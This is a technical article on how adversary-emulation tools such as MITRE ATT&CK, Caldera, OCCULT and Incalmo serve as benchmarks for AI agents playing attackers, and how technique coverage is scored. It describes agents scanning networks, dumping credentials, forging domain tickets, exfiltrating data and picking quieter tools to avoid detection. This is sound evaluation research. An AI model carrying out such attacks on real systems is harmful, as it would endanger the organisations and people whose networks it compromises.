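# Adversary-emulation frameworks as benchmarks for autonomous AI agents

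## Adversary emulation and how an AI agent is tested with it

Adversary emulation means reproducing a real attacker's documented behaviour on a test network. Security teams use it to find out whether an organisation would notice and stop a particular group of intruders. They usually describe the intruders' actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. For a long time, people did most of this work by hand, with some help from scripts. Researchers now also give the attacker's role to AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them run commands and read the results, and count what each agent manages to do. The exercise then serves as a benchmark that measures the agent more than the network, although neither ATT&CK nor the older tools were designed for that purpose.

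### The ATT&CK vocabulary

ATT&CK sorts attackers' behaviour first by tactic and then by technique. A tactic is an attacker's immediate purpose, which MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls the "why" of an action, and a technique is a catalogued way of achieving it. For example, an intruder who has just gained control of one office computer may not know what network it belongs to. Finding out falls under the discovery tactic. One technique for doing so is System Network Configuration Discovery, which means reading the machine's own network settings to learn what else might be within reach.

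A procedure is one concrete way of carrying out a technique on a particular system. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), MITRE's own account of the catalogue's design, gives two procedures for this technique. The intruder can run the small Windows utility that displays network settings, or get the same details through a function of PowerShell, the scripting language built into Windows. A sensor that records only launches of the utility would miss the PowerShell procedure, so Strom and colleagues ask anyone who claims to cover a technique to say which procedures the claim includes.

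Some techniques are divided into sub-techniques. OS Credential Dumping, under the credential access tactic, means copying passwords or their equivalents out of an operating system. Its sub-techniques name the source, such as the memory of the Windows process that handles logins or the password files of a Linux machine. A single procedure can also fall under several entries. In MITRE's example, one theft of credentials involves using PowerShell, injecting code into another process and reading the memory of the login process. Each of these has its own entry, so the number of techniques can differ from the number of actions.

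ATT&CK also has a group profile for each named threat group, which lists the techniques that public reports attribute to the group. The profile does not put the techniques in order, and ATT&CK does not put its tactics in order either. MITRE points out that an intruder's purposes change during an operation and that some tactics may never occur. When a benchmark divides an attack into phases, its designers have put the tactics in order themselves.

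MITRE built the catalogue to describe attacks that had happened. It came out of FMX, a research environment that MITRE set up in 2010 in a live part of its corporate network, where one team emulated known intruders and another tried to detect them. Both teams needed a common list of behaviours. The first version dates from September 2013, and the public release of May 2015 had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. By October 2026, the part on enterprise networks had grown to 15 tactics, 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques and 178 groups, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026); MITRE had split one of the older tactics in two that April. The entries come mainly from published threat intelligence and incident reports. They record that attackers use a technique, but don't rate how difficult it is or how much harm it does.

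FMX measured how well the defenders detected documented behaviour. But Strom and colleagues write that even for defenders the catalogue "is not intended to provide a checklist", and they call coverage of every technique unrealistic. The uses they list do not include grading an attacker, whether human or AI.

### Emulation plans, Caldera and Atomic Red Team

An emulation plan turns a group profile into a scenario. It specifies the steps, their order, the purpose of each and the final objective, and it usually describes the network on which the steps make sense. MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations, a programme that tests commercial security products, has published several. Its plan for APT29, a group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence, includes instructions for setting up the target machines. Such plans take a great deal of expert work, and Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Fully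 Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence*, count only 14 scenarios in that library from 2019 to 2025.

Choi and colleagues instead had language models write the plans from incident reports. The model first extracts the attacker's goals from the report and leaves out details specific to the victim, such as addresses, accounts and file paths. It then uses a description of the test network to turn each goal into concrete steps, and records which steps depend on others. When steps fail, the system classifies the failure and has the model attempt a repair, up to three times. On 11 reports from the Korea Internet & Security Agency, the best of four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced plans averaging 27.3 steps, and 84% of the steps ran successfully after repair. Although most steps ran, the plans had a recall of 52% against the reports, so they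 missed about half of the reported behaviour.

The steps in this study ran on Caldera, MITRE's open-source platform for automated emulation, which MITRE (2026) is now contributing to the Apache Software Foundation's incubator. A central server directs small programs on the machines of the test network. Caldera calls these programs agents, which invites confusion: they check in with the server at intervals, carry out what it has assigned to them and send back the output. They decide nothing. (Below, "AI agent" always means the system that makes the decisions.)

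A Caldera agent carries out abilities, each of which implements one ATT&CK technique for a given operating system. An adversary profile is the set of abilities available to the emulated attacker. During an operation, parsers on the server extract facts (identifiable pieces of information, such as a user name or the location of a directory) from the output, and the server fills these into later abilities. For example, an ability that compresses a directory of sensitive files cannot run until an earlier ability has found one. According to Caldera's *Learning the terminology*, an ability becomes available to an agent once the required facts exist, provided that the machine can run it and the agent has not already done so (unless the ability is repeatable).

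The planner then picks the next ability. Three of the planners that come with Caldera are very simple. One follows the order written in the profile, another runs everything at once, and the last groups abilities by tactic. None of them works towards a goal. Alford, Lawrence and Kouremetis (2022) explain in *CALDERA* that earlier versions did, but the library of abilities grew faster than the developers could write the formal conditions and effects that goal-oriented planning requires. The Look Ahead Planner, added later, again takes into account what an ability may lead to.

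Atomic Red Team is a library of short, portable tests, most of which a defender can use one at a time, running the test for a technique and then checking whether an alarm went off. Hackländer-Jansen, Uetz and Henze (2025), in *Bounty Hunter*, find that it has tests for 14 of the 15 tactics but no planning component. Caldera imports many of these tests as abilities. In a Caldera operation, a failed search for a directory can block the theft of its files, because the later ability lacks a fact that it needs. In a single-technique test, the tester supplies whatever the technique requires. An AI agent that passed every single-technique test would therefore have shown that it can carry out techniques individually, but not that it can get from one to the next unaided.

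### Four kinds of security test on one network

Adversary emulation is easily confused with related practices, and AI benchmarks borrow from all of them. A small company's network, for example, might have two office workstations and a domain controller, the server that checks every login.

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the organisers hide a secret string, the flag, on the domain controller and may build in a deliberate weakness that leads to it. Whoever submits the flag gets the points, regardless of how they obtained it. The weakness need not resemble anything that real intruders exploit.

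A penetration tester works for the company and looks for weaknesses in an agreed set of machines, often exploiting those weaknesses to prove they are real. The tester then gives the company a list of things to repair. If the tester finds an outdated service on one workstation and an easily guessed password on the other, the test has succeeded, whether or not any known group attacks in that way.

Breach-and-attack simulation automatically tests the company's defences. A commercial product carries out individual attack steps on the three machines, whose layout it already has, and records which steps the defences blocked or reported. In *Autonomous Emulation of Adversary Procedures in the (Pre-)Compromise Domain*, Bakker (2022) distinguishes these products, which simulate single steps against known environments, from autonomous emulation, which has to find an attacker's path through an unknown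 environment.

A company begins adversary emulation by choosing which attacker to imitate. If it fears APT29, for example, the testers use that group's documented techniques to move from a first foothold on a workstation towards the domain controller, while the company checks at each stage whether its people and tools respond. Strom and colleagues distinguish this from red teaming, in which skilled testers also pursue an objective and try to avoid detection, but don't follow intelligence about any particular group.

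People use these terms much more loosely than the definitions suggest, so a benchmark's label is weak evidence of what it tests. Bakker notes that "emulation" and "simulation" seem to be interchangeable in practice. He adds that strict emulation requires accurate intelligence on the attacker, and that practical constraints can make it very hard or even impossible. MITRE itself introduces Caldera as an adversary emulation platform for running "breach-and-attack simulation exercises".

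The difference matters for scoring. Suppose an AI agent following the APT29 plan finds an administrator's password in a forgotten file and uses it to log in to the domain controller at once, skipping half of the plan. The agent would score well on a benchmark that measures whether it reaches the objective, but poorly on one that measures how closely it follows the plan. Both benchmarks may be described as adversary emulation.

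### Automated attackers before language models

Well before language models could attempt it, computer scientists were writing programs that choose their own attack steps, which they treated as a planning problem. The basic method comes from STRIPS, a 1971 planning system that gives every action a pre-condition (what must be true before it) and a post-condition (what is true afterwards). A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action's pre-conditions are met by what came before.

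Attacks are hard to fit into this scheme because an intruder does not know the network. Some researchers therefore used partially observable Markov decision processes, models in which the decision-maker cannot see the true state, keeps a probability for each possible state and revises these probabilities after every observation. In such a model, a scan can be worth running just for the information it provides. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues object that this work, like most academic attack planning, computed the whole sequence in advance and could not adapt when an action failed. In MITRE's first Caldera papers, from 2016 on, the system plans during the attack. It chooses an action, carries it out, looks at the result and chooses again. By 2017 the same group was comparing automated strategies with one another. The idea of ranking autonomous attackers therefore predates the language models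 to which researchers now apply it.

Bounty Hunter, which its developers released as a plug-in for Caldera and described in December 2025, shows what a planner without a language model can do today. It keeps a set K of things it has found out about the target. Each action has a reward, a set of pre-conditions and a set of post-conditions. The action can run only if K contains all its pre-conditions, and if it succeeds, its post-conditions join K. The user names one or more goal actions, and the planner computes for every action a future reward:

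f(a, d) = r(a) · g^d + max f(a′, d + 1)

r(a) is the action's own reward, d is the number of steps from the present to that action, g is a discount factor below 1, and the maximum is over the actions a′ that could follow action a because it supplies something they need. The planner picks the action with the highest value among those that can run now.

In this example, the goal is to steal a directory of sensitive files, which has a reward of 1,000. Every other action has a reward of 1, and g = 0.4. Compressing the directory leads directly to the goal and is worth 1 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 401. Finding the directory is one step earlier and is worth 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 × 1,000, or about 161. Compression has the higher value, but the planner can't compress a directory until it has found one, so it searches first. The conditions and rewards produce the right order without anyone specifying it.

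Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues tried this on a network much like the one above, with two Windows 10 workstations and a domain controller. They gave the planner more than 1,700 actions, 22 of them derived from an APT29 emulation plan, and a range of network addresses to scan. The goal was to forge a "golden ticket", a false credential that lets its holder pose as any user of the network. The planner scanned for machines, got into one by guessing a password and collected information about the domain. It then searched local scripts for an administrator's credentials and found none. It switched to another action with the same post-condition, reading credentials from memory, after first obtaining the higher privileges this required. With the administrator's password, it extracted the necessary secrets from the domain controller and forged the ticket. The attack took about 12.5 minutes, mostly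 spent running commands and waiting for Caldera's agents to check in.

Two further experiments are relevant to benchmarking. In one, the developers scored each action by how easily defenders can detect it and multiplied the future reward by a power of that score. Changing the exponent from 1 to −1 made the planner switch from a well-known reconnaissance script to a quieter alternative that uses tools already present in Windows. In the other, the planner chose actions at random, with probabilities proportional to future reward, and the developers repeated the attack 1,000 times. This produced 999 different sequences, between 4 and 57 actions long. Raising the goal's reward tenfold reduced the number of different sequences to 628 and the average length from 15.6 actions to 5.2. The same attacker with the same goal on the same network can therefore produce very different lists of techniques,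 and the size of the goal's reward affects how long those lists are. Fixing the random seed makes a sequence repeatable.

The developers also report that Bounty Hunter emulates techniques from all 15 tactics. That figure, if correct, describes the library as a whole and is a poor guide to what any one attack exercises. The attack just described consisted of about ten actions, mostly for reconnaissance, discovery and credential access. The planner is also not fully autonomous, because people must write the conditions of each action and the initial break-in follows short sequences that the user has prepared. Because the planner pursues reward so strictly, it may stop after stealing a single file when a human intruder would have collected more.

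Still, a planner that chooses abilities from a library by a discounted sum of rewards is an obvious baseline. A language-model agent that compromises the same network in the same time has not yet shown that it can do more than this planner could with a good library. The agent's possible advantage is that it can write procedures that no library contains. These are harder to score, because every Caldera ability is labelled with its technique, while a new command from the model has no label.

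### The anatomy of a test

An adversary-emulation test of an AI agent has several parts, and changing any of them can change the result.

The cyber range is the isolated network of real or virtual machines where the attack takes place. It includes defences as well as weaknesses. For example, common antivirus software blocks Caldera's standard agents, and Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues turned off Microsoft's antivirus software for their experiment, which they concede makes the experiment less realistic. Each run (one complete attempt by one agent) should begin from a fresh copy of the range, because traces of one attempt may help or hinder the next.

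The starting foothold is what the agent has when the test begins. It may be an address range, as for Bounty Hunter, an ordinary user's account on one workstation, or control of that machine. Many emulation tools assume that the intruder is already inside, and a test that starts there does not show whether the agent could break in. The objective is the state that ends the attack successfully, such as control of the domain controller or possession of a certain file. Designers also have to decide how much of the route to reveal, because an agent with the full emulation plan has a much easier task than one given only the objective.

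The scaffold is the software that connects the model to the range and gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Caldera provides most of this for Bounty Hunter. A scaffold may give a language model either a bare command line or a menu of ready-made attack actions. With a menu, the agent's performance partly reflects the skill of whoever wrote the actions.

The budget limits the attempt in time, steps, text processed or money. A planner with a finite library does not need a budget. For example, the version of Caldera described in MITRE's *CALDERA Automating Adversary Emulation* (2017) stopped by itself when it had exhausted its toolkit. A language model can keep composing new attempts until the testers stop it, so the point at which they do is part of the result.

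Validation signals are the observable evidence that a benchmark accepts as proof that a step succeeded. Some signals are much stronger proof than others. For credential access, the signal might be that a command finished without an error, that the output contained something that looked like a password, or that the password opened an account.

Finally, the benchmark condenses the signals into a numerical score. Technique coverage is the share of a stated set of techniques that the agent carried out successfully. Phase coverage is the share of the attack's ordered phases or steps that it completed, and end-to-end success means reaching the final objective by any route. Suppose a plan for the three-machine network has eight steps, each with a different technique. One agent completes the first six but fails to get into the domain controller, so its technique coverage and phase coverage are both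 75%, without end-to-end success. Another completes the first two steps, finds the forgotten password, logs in to the domain controller and carries out the eighth step there. It reaches the objective with 37.5% technique coverage, and its phase coverage depends on whether the benchmark gives credit for the five steps it didn't need.

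## Knowing an attack technique, choosing it and carrying it out

A benchmark may credit an agent with an attack technique for answering a question about it, selecting it from a menu of prepared actions, or carrying it out with commands the agent wrote itself. All three can appear under the same ATT&CK name, although a model that does well at one may fail at another.

### The same technique in three tests

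Exploit Public-Facing Application is the technique of breaking in through a flaw in software that anyone can reach from the internet. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes how intruders used it in 2017 against Equifax, an American credit bureau. Two of Equifax's web servers ran a version of Apache Struts, a toolkit for building web applications, with a flaw that had been public for two months.

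A knowledge test might describe such a server and ask what an intruder would try on it. To test choosing, a benchmark could show the agent a scan of the server and a menu of actions, one of which runs a finished exploit (a program that takes advantage of the Struts flaw). The agent then only has to match the exploit to the server. In a test of execution, the agent gets a command line and has to write the exploit itself, and a small mistake can make the attempt fail.

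Singer and colleagues saw Claude Sonnet 4, working from a command line, correctly target the Struts flaw but write a long, complicated exploit that was wrong and failed. A model that gets this far would very likely answer a multiple-choice question about the flaw correctly, and it might well have broken in if it could have picked a finished exploit from a menu. On a network, such a failure also keeps the agent from trying later techniques, because it never sees the weaknesses behind the server it could not enter.

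Some tests fall between knowledge and execution. Splunk's *Autonomous Adversaries* describes one for Ingress Tool Transfer, the technique of bringing programs into a compromised network. The test checks whether the model's answer contains one of the common file-transfer methods. An answer that names a suitable utility but misuses it could therefore pass.

A model may also fail a knowledge test on a technique it can carry out. For example, Stanford AIMS Lab lists a multiple-choice question on the ATT&CK identification number for System Information Discovery. An agent can find out which operating system a machine runs without knowing that number.

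### OCCULT

OCCULT is MITRE's framework for testing what language models could contribute to cyberattacks. In *OCCULT*, Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues (2025) want to move beyond all-or-nothing tests, such as capture-the-flag exercises, and relate each result to a realistic threat. The framework classifies every test along three dimensions (summarised in Cyber Security News, *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats*). The capability area is the part of an attack being tested, such as lateral movement (getting from one machine to another). The use of the model ranges from answering a human attacker's questions, through working with a platform such as Caldera, to running the attack alone. Reasoning power is the amount of planning, perception, revision and generalisation the test demands.

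MITRE built three benchmarks to test the framework. The Threat Actor Competency Test for LLMs, or TACTL, is a multiple-choice test based on attack scenarios. A red-teaming specialist wrote it, and the software varies details such as addresses and user names so that a model can't rely on memorised answers. In one scenario, Ground to Crown, the attacker aims to control a Windows domain. In *What Lies Beneath the Surface*, their slides for the Black Hat security conference, Kouremetis, Dotter and Byrne (2024) say that this scenario covers 46 techniques and all 14 tactics that ATT&CK then had. Cyber Security News gives 44 techniques and 30 questions for the later version. Some questions must therefore count towards more than one technique, so a model's result for a technique may rest on a single answer.

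In the 2024 slides, the models answered 70% of Ground to Crown correctly on average. They did well on scheduling tasks on a machine and badly on brute force, which means guessing passwords. By February 2025, DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered more than 90% of the TACTL questions correctly, the first model to do so in MITRE's tests. Cyber Security News puts its score at 91.8% on a longer version with 183 questions, compared with 85.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On that version, the models averaged below 50% on password spraying, which means trying one common password on many accounts. (The detailed scores from this trade site deserve less weight than MITRE's own figures, although its score for DeepSeek-R1 agrees with them.)

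BloodHound Equivalency tests whether a model can replace BloodHound, a specialised tool that maps the accounts, groups and machines in Active Directory, Microsoft's directory for managing a Windows network. BloodHound also finds chains of permissions that lead to an administrator's powers. For the benchmark, software generates a random directory, and BloodHound runs 12 ready-made queries on it. The model gets a description of each query in ordinary language and must answer it from the data, reading about 32,000 tokens (word fragments) per query. The benchmark treats BloodHound's answer as correct and counts the items the two answers share. According to Cyber Security News, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B identified 52.5% of the high-value targets.

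Nguyen and Vu use similar tasks but have the model write the database query, and their results show that valid queries are often wrong. They trained an open model, Mixtral-8×7B, on 2,768 examples derived from 346 question-query pairs. Across ten tasks on five artificial directories, the share of queries that the database could parse rose from 80% to 94%, but the share of correct answers rose only from 34% to 42%. A benchmark that counted every query that parsed as a success would have more than doubled the trained model's score.

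CyberLayer, the third benchmark, is a simulated network in which the model acts as the attacker. It offers more than 60 actions based on real tools and records every event. In a small scenario described in the 2024 slides, the model has to get from one given machine to another without guidance. MITRE ran it 15 times per model and counted the actions (fewer is better). Cyber Security News reports that Llama 3.1-70B needed 8 steps and left 32 traces in the worm scenario, while Cohere's Command R+ needed 34 and left 200. Kouremetis and colleagues find marked improvements over earlier models in the Llama and Mixtral families.

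These benchmarks mainly test knowledge and choice. Passing TACTL shows that a model has knowledge of attack techniques, and doing well in CyberLayer shows that it can select useful actions in a sensible order. Neither result shows that the model can carry out those actions on a real operating system. In the 2024 slides, Kouremetis and colleagues themselves classify TACTL and BloodHound Equivalency as tests of a knowledge assistant with low reasoning power, and CyberLayer as a test of a model that shares control, with medium reasoning power. They don't classify any of the three as a test of an attacker working alone.

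The models are also old by now. MITRE (2025) announced another Black Hat presentation of OCCULT that August, but the notice contains no new scores. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI as of April 2026 makes offensive capabilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 did. The OCCULT scores are therefore a poor estimate of what current models can do. The three dimensions will stay useful for longer because they apply to new models too.

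### Attack plans written from incident reports

Choi and colleagues built a system that turns incident reports into Caldera abilities. The model writes the commands itself, and they run on real Windows machines, so the system is a particular kind of execution test.

The process runs without human help, from reading the report to repairing failed steps, and the model also labels each step with a technique. People still have to set up the network and describe it to the model. In one example, the description includes the target's address, a working username and password, the page that accepts uploads, the tools available on the attacker's server and the location of the files to steal. The tests used up to three machines, with Microsoft's antivirus software turned off.

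Choi and colleagues ran each of the four models five times on each of 11 reports. One of their two main measures was how closely the plan matched the report. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 74% of the techniques in the plans also appeared in the reports. The plans missed about half of the reported behaviour, partly because of labelling. For example, a report might list collecting stolen data in one place and compressing it as two techniques, while the model combined them in one step and recorded only the compression.

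The other measurement was the share of steps that ran successfully, which for Sonnet 4.5 rose from 70% at the first attempt to 84% after repair. This figure is hard to interpret without the length of the plan, because a model can raise its success rate by attempting fewer steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate of the four models, at 88%, but its plans averaged only 13.3 steps, about half as many as Sonnet 4.5's, and matched the reports least well.

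Sonnet 4.5's plans produced 476 failures, of which 245 were syntax errors in commands, such as misplaced quotation marks. The repair stage fixed a third of all failures. It fixed 41% of the syntax errors, but only 27% of the 117 failures caused by missing permissions or failed earlier steps.

A comparison with AURORA, an earlier system, gives a rough idea of how much prepared actions help. AURORA also starts from incident reports, but a conventional planner assembles the attack from a library of 5,555 actions. On ten of AURORA's reports, 61% of its steps ran successfully. When Sonnet 4.5 wrote the commands for the same reports, 33% of the steps ran at the first attempt and 65% after repair. The gap at the first attempt probably reflects the difficulty of writing commands from scratch, as Choi and colleagues suggest. However, the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because AURORA used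 a different model and the plans differed in content and length.

Even so, the system tests plan-writing more than adaptation. The model writes the whole plan before the first command runs, using the description, which already contains most of what an intruder would have to find out. If one step searches for other machines, later steps don't need the result, because the model has taken the addresses from the description. After a failure, the model may rewrite the command that failed, but it doesn't look for another way into the network. For example, if a stolen password had expired, the system would try to correct the login command, while an intruder would search for another password.

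The instructions also allow the model to insert a stand-in, such as a command that only prints text, where a real command is impossible. Choi and colleagues don't report how often this happened, so the number of steps that ran may overstate the number of attacks carried out. This defect is tolerable for a security team that wants a scenario based on a recent incident and can check and correct the result. But the success rate is little help in judging how well an autonomous attacker can gather information for itself.

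### Incalmo and MHBench

Singer and colleagues gave the model much less information. It received a range of addresses and a goal, and had to find its own way through the network. Their benchmark, MHBench, consists of 40 virtual networks with 22 to 50 machines each. They designed ten by hand, drawing on earlier research and reported attacks such as the one on Equifax, and generated the other 30 by algorithm. The agent has to steal important files in ten of the networks and gain full control of important machines in the rest. Each network has 2 to 48 of these critical assets. The networks have no active defenders, and all their weaknesses are of known kinds.

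The best existing system that Singer and colleagues tested was ExpertPromptShell, which gives the model a command line and a prompt written with an expert's help. With Sonnet 4, it succeeded in 3 of the 40 networks. Success meant reaching at least one asset in at least one of five runs, each limited to 75 minutes, so even this low figure is generous. They also tested Caldera's planners on ten networks. The planners had more than 1,000 actions to choose from, but they reached no assets and frequently attacked the machine they were supposed to be working from.

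Singer and colleagues then reviewed the logs of ExpertPromptShell by hand. Depending on the model and the network, between 47% and 90% of its tasks were irrelevant to the attack, such as trying to exploit services that had no exploitable flaw. Wrong commands spoiled between 6% and 41% (the paper gives this both as a share of all tasks and as a share of the relevant ones). Sonnet 4 also often controlled a captured machine by repeating the exploit for every new command, which becomes unreliable as the chain of machines grows. The output of earlier commands accumulated in the model's input. In one run, 108 commands added 54,000 tokens of output, including a list of file paths more than 30,000 characters long.

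Incalmo, the proposed remedy, is a layer of software between the model and the network. The model plans with five high-level tasks: scanning a network, moving to another machine, gaining higher privileges on it, searching it for information and taking data out. It specifies these tasks in short programs, which conventional software translates into commands. Other services keep a database of what the attack has discovered, work out possible routes and maintain contact with the captured machines.

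On the network modelled on Equifax, Sonnet 4 began by ordering a scan. The software found vulnerable web servers and, at the model's request, broke into one, which turned out to be a dead end. The model then had it break into another and search for information, which turned up login details in plain text. The model ordered the software to use these to capture the databases and exfiltrate their contents. The model decided when to look for login details and where to use them, while the software identified the flaw, ran the exploit and found a path for getting the data out of the network.

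With this division of labour, Sonnet 4 succeeded in 37 of the 40 networks, and in 28 of those it succeeded in all five runs. It collected every critical asset in only 9 networks, even with the results of all the runs combined. Singer and colleagues also tested several variants of the layer to find out which parts mattered. The table shows the results for the main ones.

| What the model had to do | Models | Networks with at least one asset reached |
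|---|---|---|
| Write its own commands | Sonnet 4 | 3 of 40 |
| Choose among 19 prepared low-level actions | Ten models | 0 of 10 for every model |
| Plan with five high-level tasks | Sonnet 4 | 37 of 40 |
| Plan with five high-level tasks | Ten models | 6 to 9 of 10, depending on the model |
| Plan with five high-level tasks and also write the commands for them | Sonnet 3.5 | 0 of 3 |

The version with 19 prepared actions is the most informative. The model could, for example, order the Struts exploit without having to write it, and could consult the database and the service that works out routes. Even so, none of the ten models reached a single asset. Singer and colleagues describe this version as similar to an OCCULT case study in which a model attacked a multi-machine network. The models' failure is a reason not to read too much into a good CyberLayer result, since success in moving between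 two simulated machines may not carry over to a whole network.

Faulty commands therefore probably don't fully explain the earlier failures. The model did slightly better when it wrote its own commands than when it chose among the 19 actions, perhaps because it could improvise on a command line but not with a short menu. Menus of prepared actions also differ in the abilities they require. A menu of five large tasks makes very different demands on the model than a menu of 19 small ones.

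### Planning ability and borrowed skill

Singer and colleagues defend the high-level tasks by pointing out that expert attackers think in terms of tasks such as reconnaissance and use established tools to carry them out. A test that makes a model compose every exploit by hand may therefore underestimate what it could do with ordinary tools. Translation also exposes planning errors that an agent stuck at the first web server would never get far enough to make. In the three networks where Incalmo failed, the attack required one scan from outside and another from inside, and the models didn't seem to account for the possibility that the two could give different results. In other runs, the model obtained one asset and stopped, although the route service could have shown it the way to more.

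The objection is that the layer keeps the errors that stop many agents out of the score. Sonnet 3.5 could plan a successful attack when conventional software carried out the tasks, but not when it had to write the commands for all of them, at least with a limit of ten exchanges per task. It succeeded in all three networks when it handled only lateral movement and left the other tasks to the software. Its ability to carry out tasks therefore varied by task, and a score for planning alone would not show where it was weak. The library of exploits raises a similar difficulty, because Singer and colleagues built both the networks and the software that attacks them. On a network with a flaw outside the library, someone would have to supply a new exploit.

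The translation layer does some of the planning itself, so the claim that translation isolates planning is also only partly right. When the model's command is to move to a certain machine, the software looks up possible routes and selects an exploit that fits. When the command is to exfiltrate data, the software finds the shortest way out. The model with 19 small actions had to make more of these decisions itself. It failed completely, possibly because models lose track of an attack over many small steps, or because they get wrong the decisions that are built into the five tasks. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. With the five tasks but no direct access to the database and the route service, the model succeeded on between one and five fewer of the ten networks, so part of the benefit came from help with information.

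A score with the layer is still good evidence about risk, because it shows what someone with both the model and the software could do. Each run in Singer and colleagues' experiments cost no more than about $15. They have published the code, although Campus Technology's *Research* (2025) reports that they intended to limit the built-in exploits to known and safe vulnerabilities. When Singer told the magazine how close the models were to operational capability, he rightly added the condition "once a proper planning and execution pipeline is provided."

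The same score is much less useful for comparing models. Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, did better with Incalmo on the Equifax network than the larger Sonnet 4 did with a command line. Ten models of very different sizes all scored between 6 and 9 networks out of 10 with Incalmo. A laboratory that compared its own model's score with Incalmo to a rival's score from a command line would mostly be measuring the effect of Incalmo. Testers need to use the same layer for every model they compare. They can measure the layer's own contribution by running the same model with and without it, as Singer and colleagues did.

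Newer models may need less of this help. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) compares two newer models on eight MHBench scenarios, with a 60-minute limit and no defence. Only Claude Opus 4.6 could sustain an attack, and it completed whole attack chains on at least two of the networks. One of these was a reduced version of the Equifax network with 6 machines, far smaller than any of the 40 networks on which Singer and colleagues tested Incalmo. The result shows progress on the benchmark's scenarios, but not whether a current model would match the 37 successes without a translation layer.

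The layer also complicates counting techniques. When a model asks to move to another machine, the software may exploit a flaw, install a program and open a channel for further commands, each of which has its own entry in ATT&CK. A network log would show several techniques, although the model chose only one action. If a benchmark credits the model with all of them, the model gets credit for more techniques than an agent that wrote one of the commands itself and failed at the next.

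## Technique coverage and the choice of denominator

Scoring an agent by its ATT&CK technique coverage requires a list of the techniques it demonstrated and a reference list to compare them with. Testers can defensibly compile each list in several ways, and their choices can change a single run's score by twenty points or more.

### Coverage, precision and recall

Let O be the set of techniques that an agent showed in a run, and P the set in the profile of the group it had to imitate. O ∩ P contains the techniques that belong to both sets, and the bars stand for the number of techniques in a set:

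precision = |O ∩ P| / |O|

recall = |O ∩ P| / |P|

Precision is the share of the agent's behaviour that fits the profile, and recall is the share of the profile that the agent reproduced. Technique coverage is recall against whatever set of techniques the testers have stated, counting only those that succeeded.

For example, a group profile has 40 techniques, but only 25 can be performed on the range because it has no phones, cloud services or industrial controllers. The agent uses 20 techniques, 14 of which are among those 25. Its precision is 14/20, or 70%. Its recall is 14/40, or 35%, for the full profile and 14/25, or 56%, for the techniques that can be performed on the range. The agent's 20 techniques are about 9% of the 227 in the enterprise part of ATT&CK.

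The 35% is more useful to a company that wants to know how closely an exercise resembled the group. The 56% is fairer to the agent, because the range had no phones to attack, but it is risky to compare across ranges. On a smaller range that permits 10 of the 40 techniques, an agent that showed 8 would score 80%, despite showing 6 fewer techniques than the agent that scored 56%. Readers can only notice this if the testers publish the counts as well as the percentage.

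It also isn't always clear which techniques a range permits. The simplest rule goes by platform, so that a network of Windows machines permits the Windows techniques. But phishing also needs someone to open the message, so it can't succeed on a range without simulated staff. A firewall that stops the agent at the edge of the network also puts most later techniques out of its reach. If testers removed those techniques from the denominator, an agent that failed early would get a higher score as a result.

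An agent can raise its precision by doing less. One that scans the network and then stops has a precision of 100% if scanning is in the profile. A technique outside the profile also isn't necessarily a mistake, because public reports may be incomplete and real intruders adapt to what they find.

### What counts as one technique

The size of a list also depends on how testers treat sub-techniques. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had a language model imitate five threat groups, and their appendix lists the techniques of each group that could occur on their ranges. The list for APT28, a group within Russian military intelligence, has 62 entries, a mix of techniques and sub-techniques. Three techniques appear alongside their own sub-techniques, so Valid Accounts takes up two entries, Brute Force three and OS Credential Dumping four. Merging every sub-technique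 into its parent leaves 49 techniques.

An agent that completed only the seven entries for Brute Force and OS Credential Dumping would cover 11% of the long list (7 of 62) but 4% of the merged one (2 of 49). On the merged list, an agent that can copy passwords from one place scores the same as one that can copy them from three. The long list gives extra weight to techniques that MITRE happens to have divided finely. Counting a parent technique alongside its sub-techniques is the hardest choice to defend, because a single guessed password then counts twice.

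Testers must also decide how many procedures an agent must complete to get credit for a technique. In the example above, they might prepare three procedures for each of the 25 permitted techniques. If the agent succeeded with exactly one procedure for each of its 14 techniques, it would score 56% under a rule that requires one success per technique, 19% if every procedure counted separately (14 of 75), and 0% under a rule that requires two successes per technique. The one-success rule is suitable for measuring what an agent can do at its best. A defender whose sensors catch only one of the three procedures needs the results for each procedure.

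Finally, testers can weight techniques by how often real attackers use them. If w is a technique's weight and x is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, then

weighted coverage = Σ w·x / Σ w

where both sums run over the stated set. Suppose that 5 of the 25 permitted techniques are common and have a weight of 30 each, while the other 20 have a weight of 5. The weights add up to 250. An agent whose 14 successes include all the common techniques scores 195/250, or 78%. If it misses all the common ones, the same number of successes gives it 70/250, or 28%.

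The number of groups that ATT&CK lists for each technique can serve as a crude weight. MITRE's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026), which covers switching off or tampering with security software, lists 33 of the 178 groups in the enterprise catalogue as having used the technique. However, each group counts once, whether it disabled antivirus software in one attack or in hundreds. The count also omits APT29 and the Russian group Sandworm, because the page records their use of the technique under particular campaigns instead. Published reports also favour attacks that somebody noticed, so techniques that help intruders stay hidden probably get too little weight.

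### How 3CB sampled the matrix

Few benchmarks could test every ATT&CK technique, so most have to sample. Anurin, Ng and colleagues (2024) made this explicit in *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*. They started from version 15.1 of ATT&CK, which had 202 techniques and 435 sub-techniques under 14 tactics, and wrote 15 tasks, each based on a technique under one of the tactics. They published 11 and kept 4 back. They wrote original tasks instead of collecting existing ones to keep models from solving them from memory.

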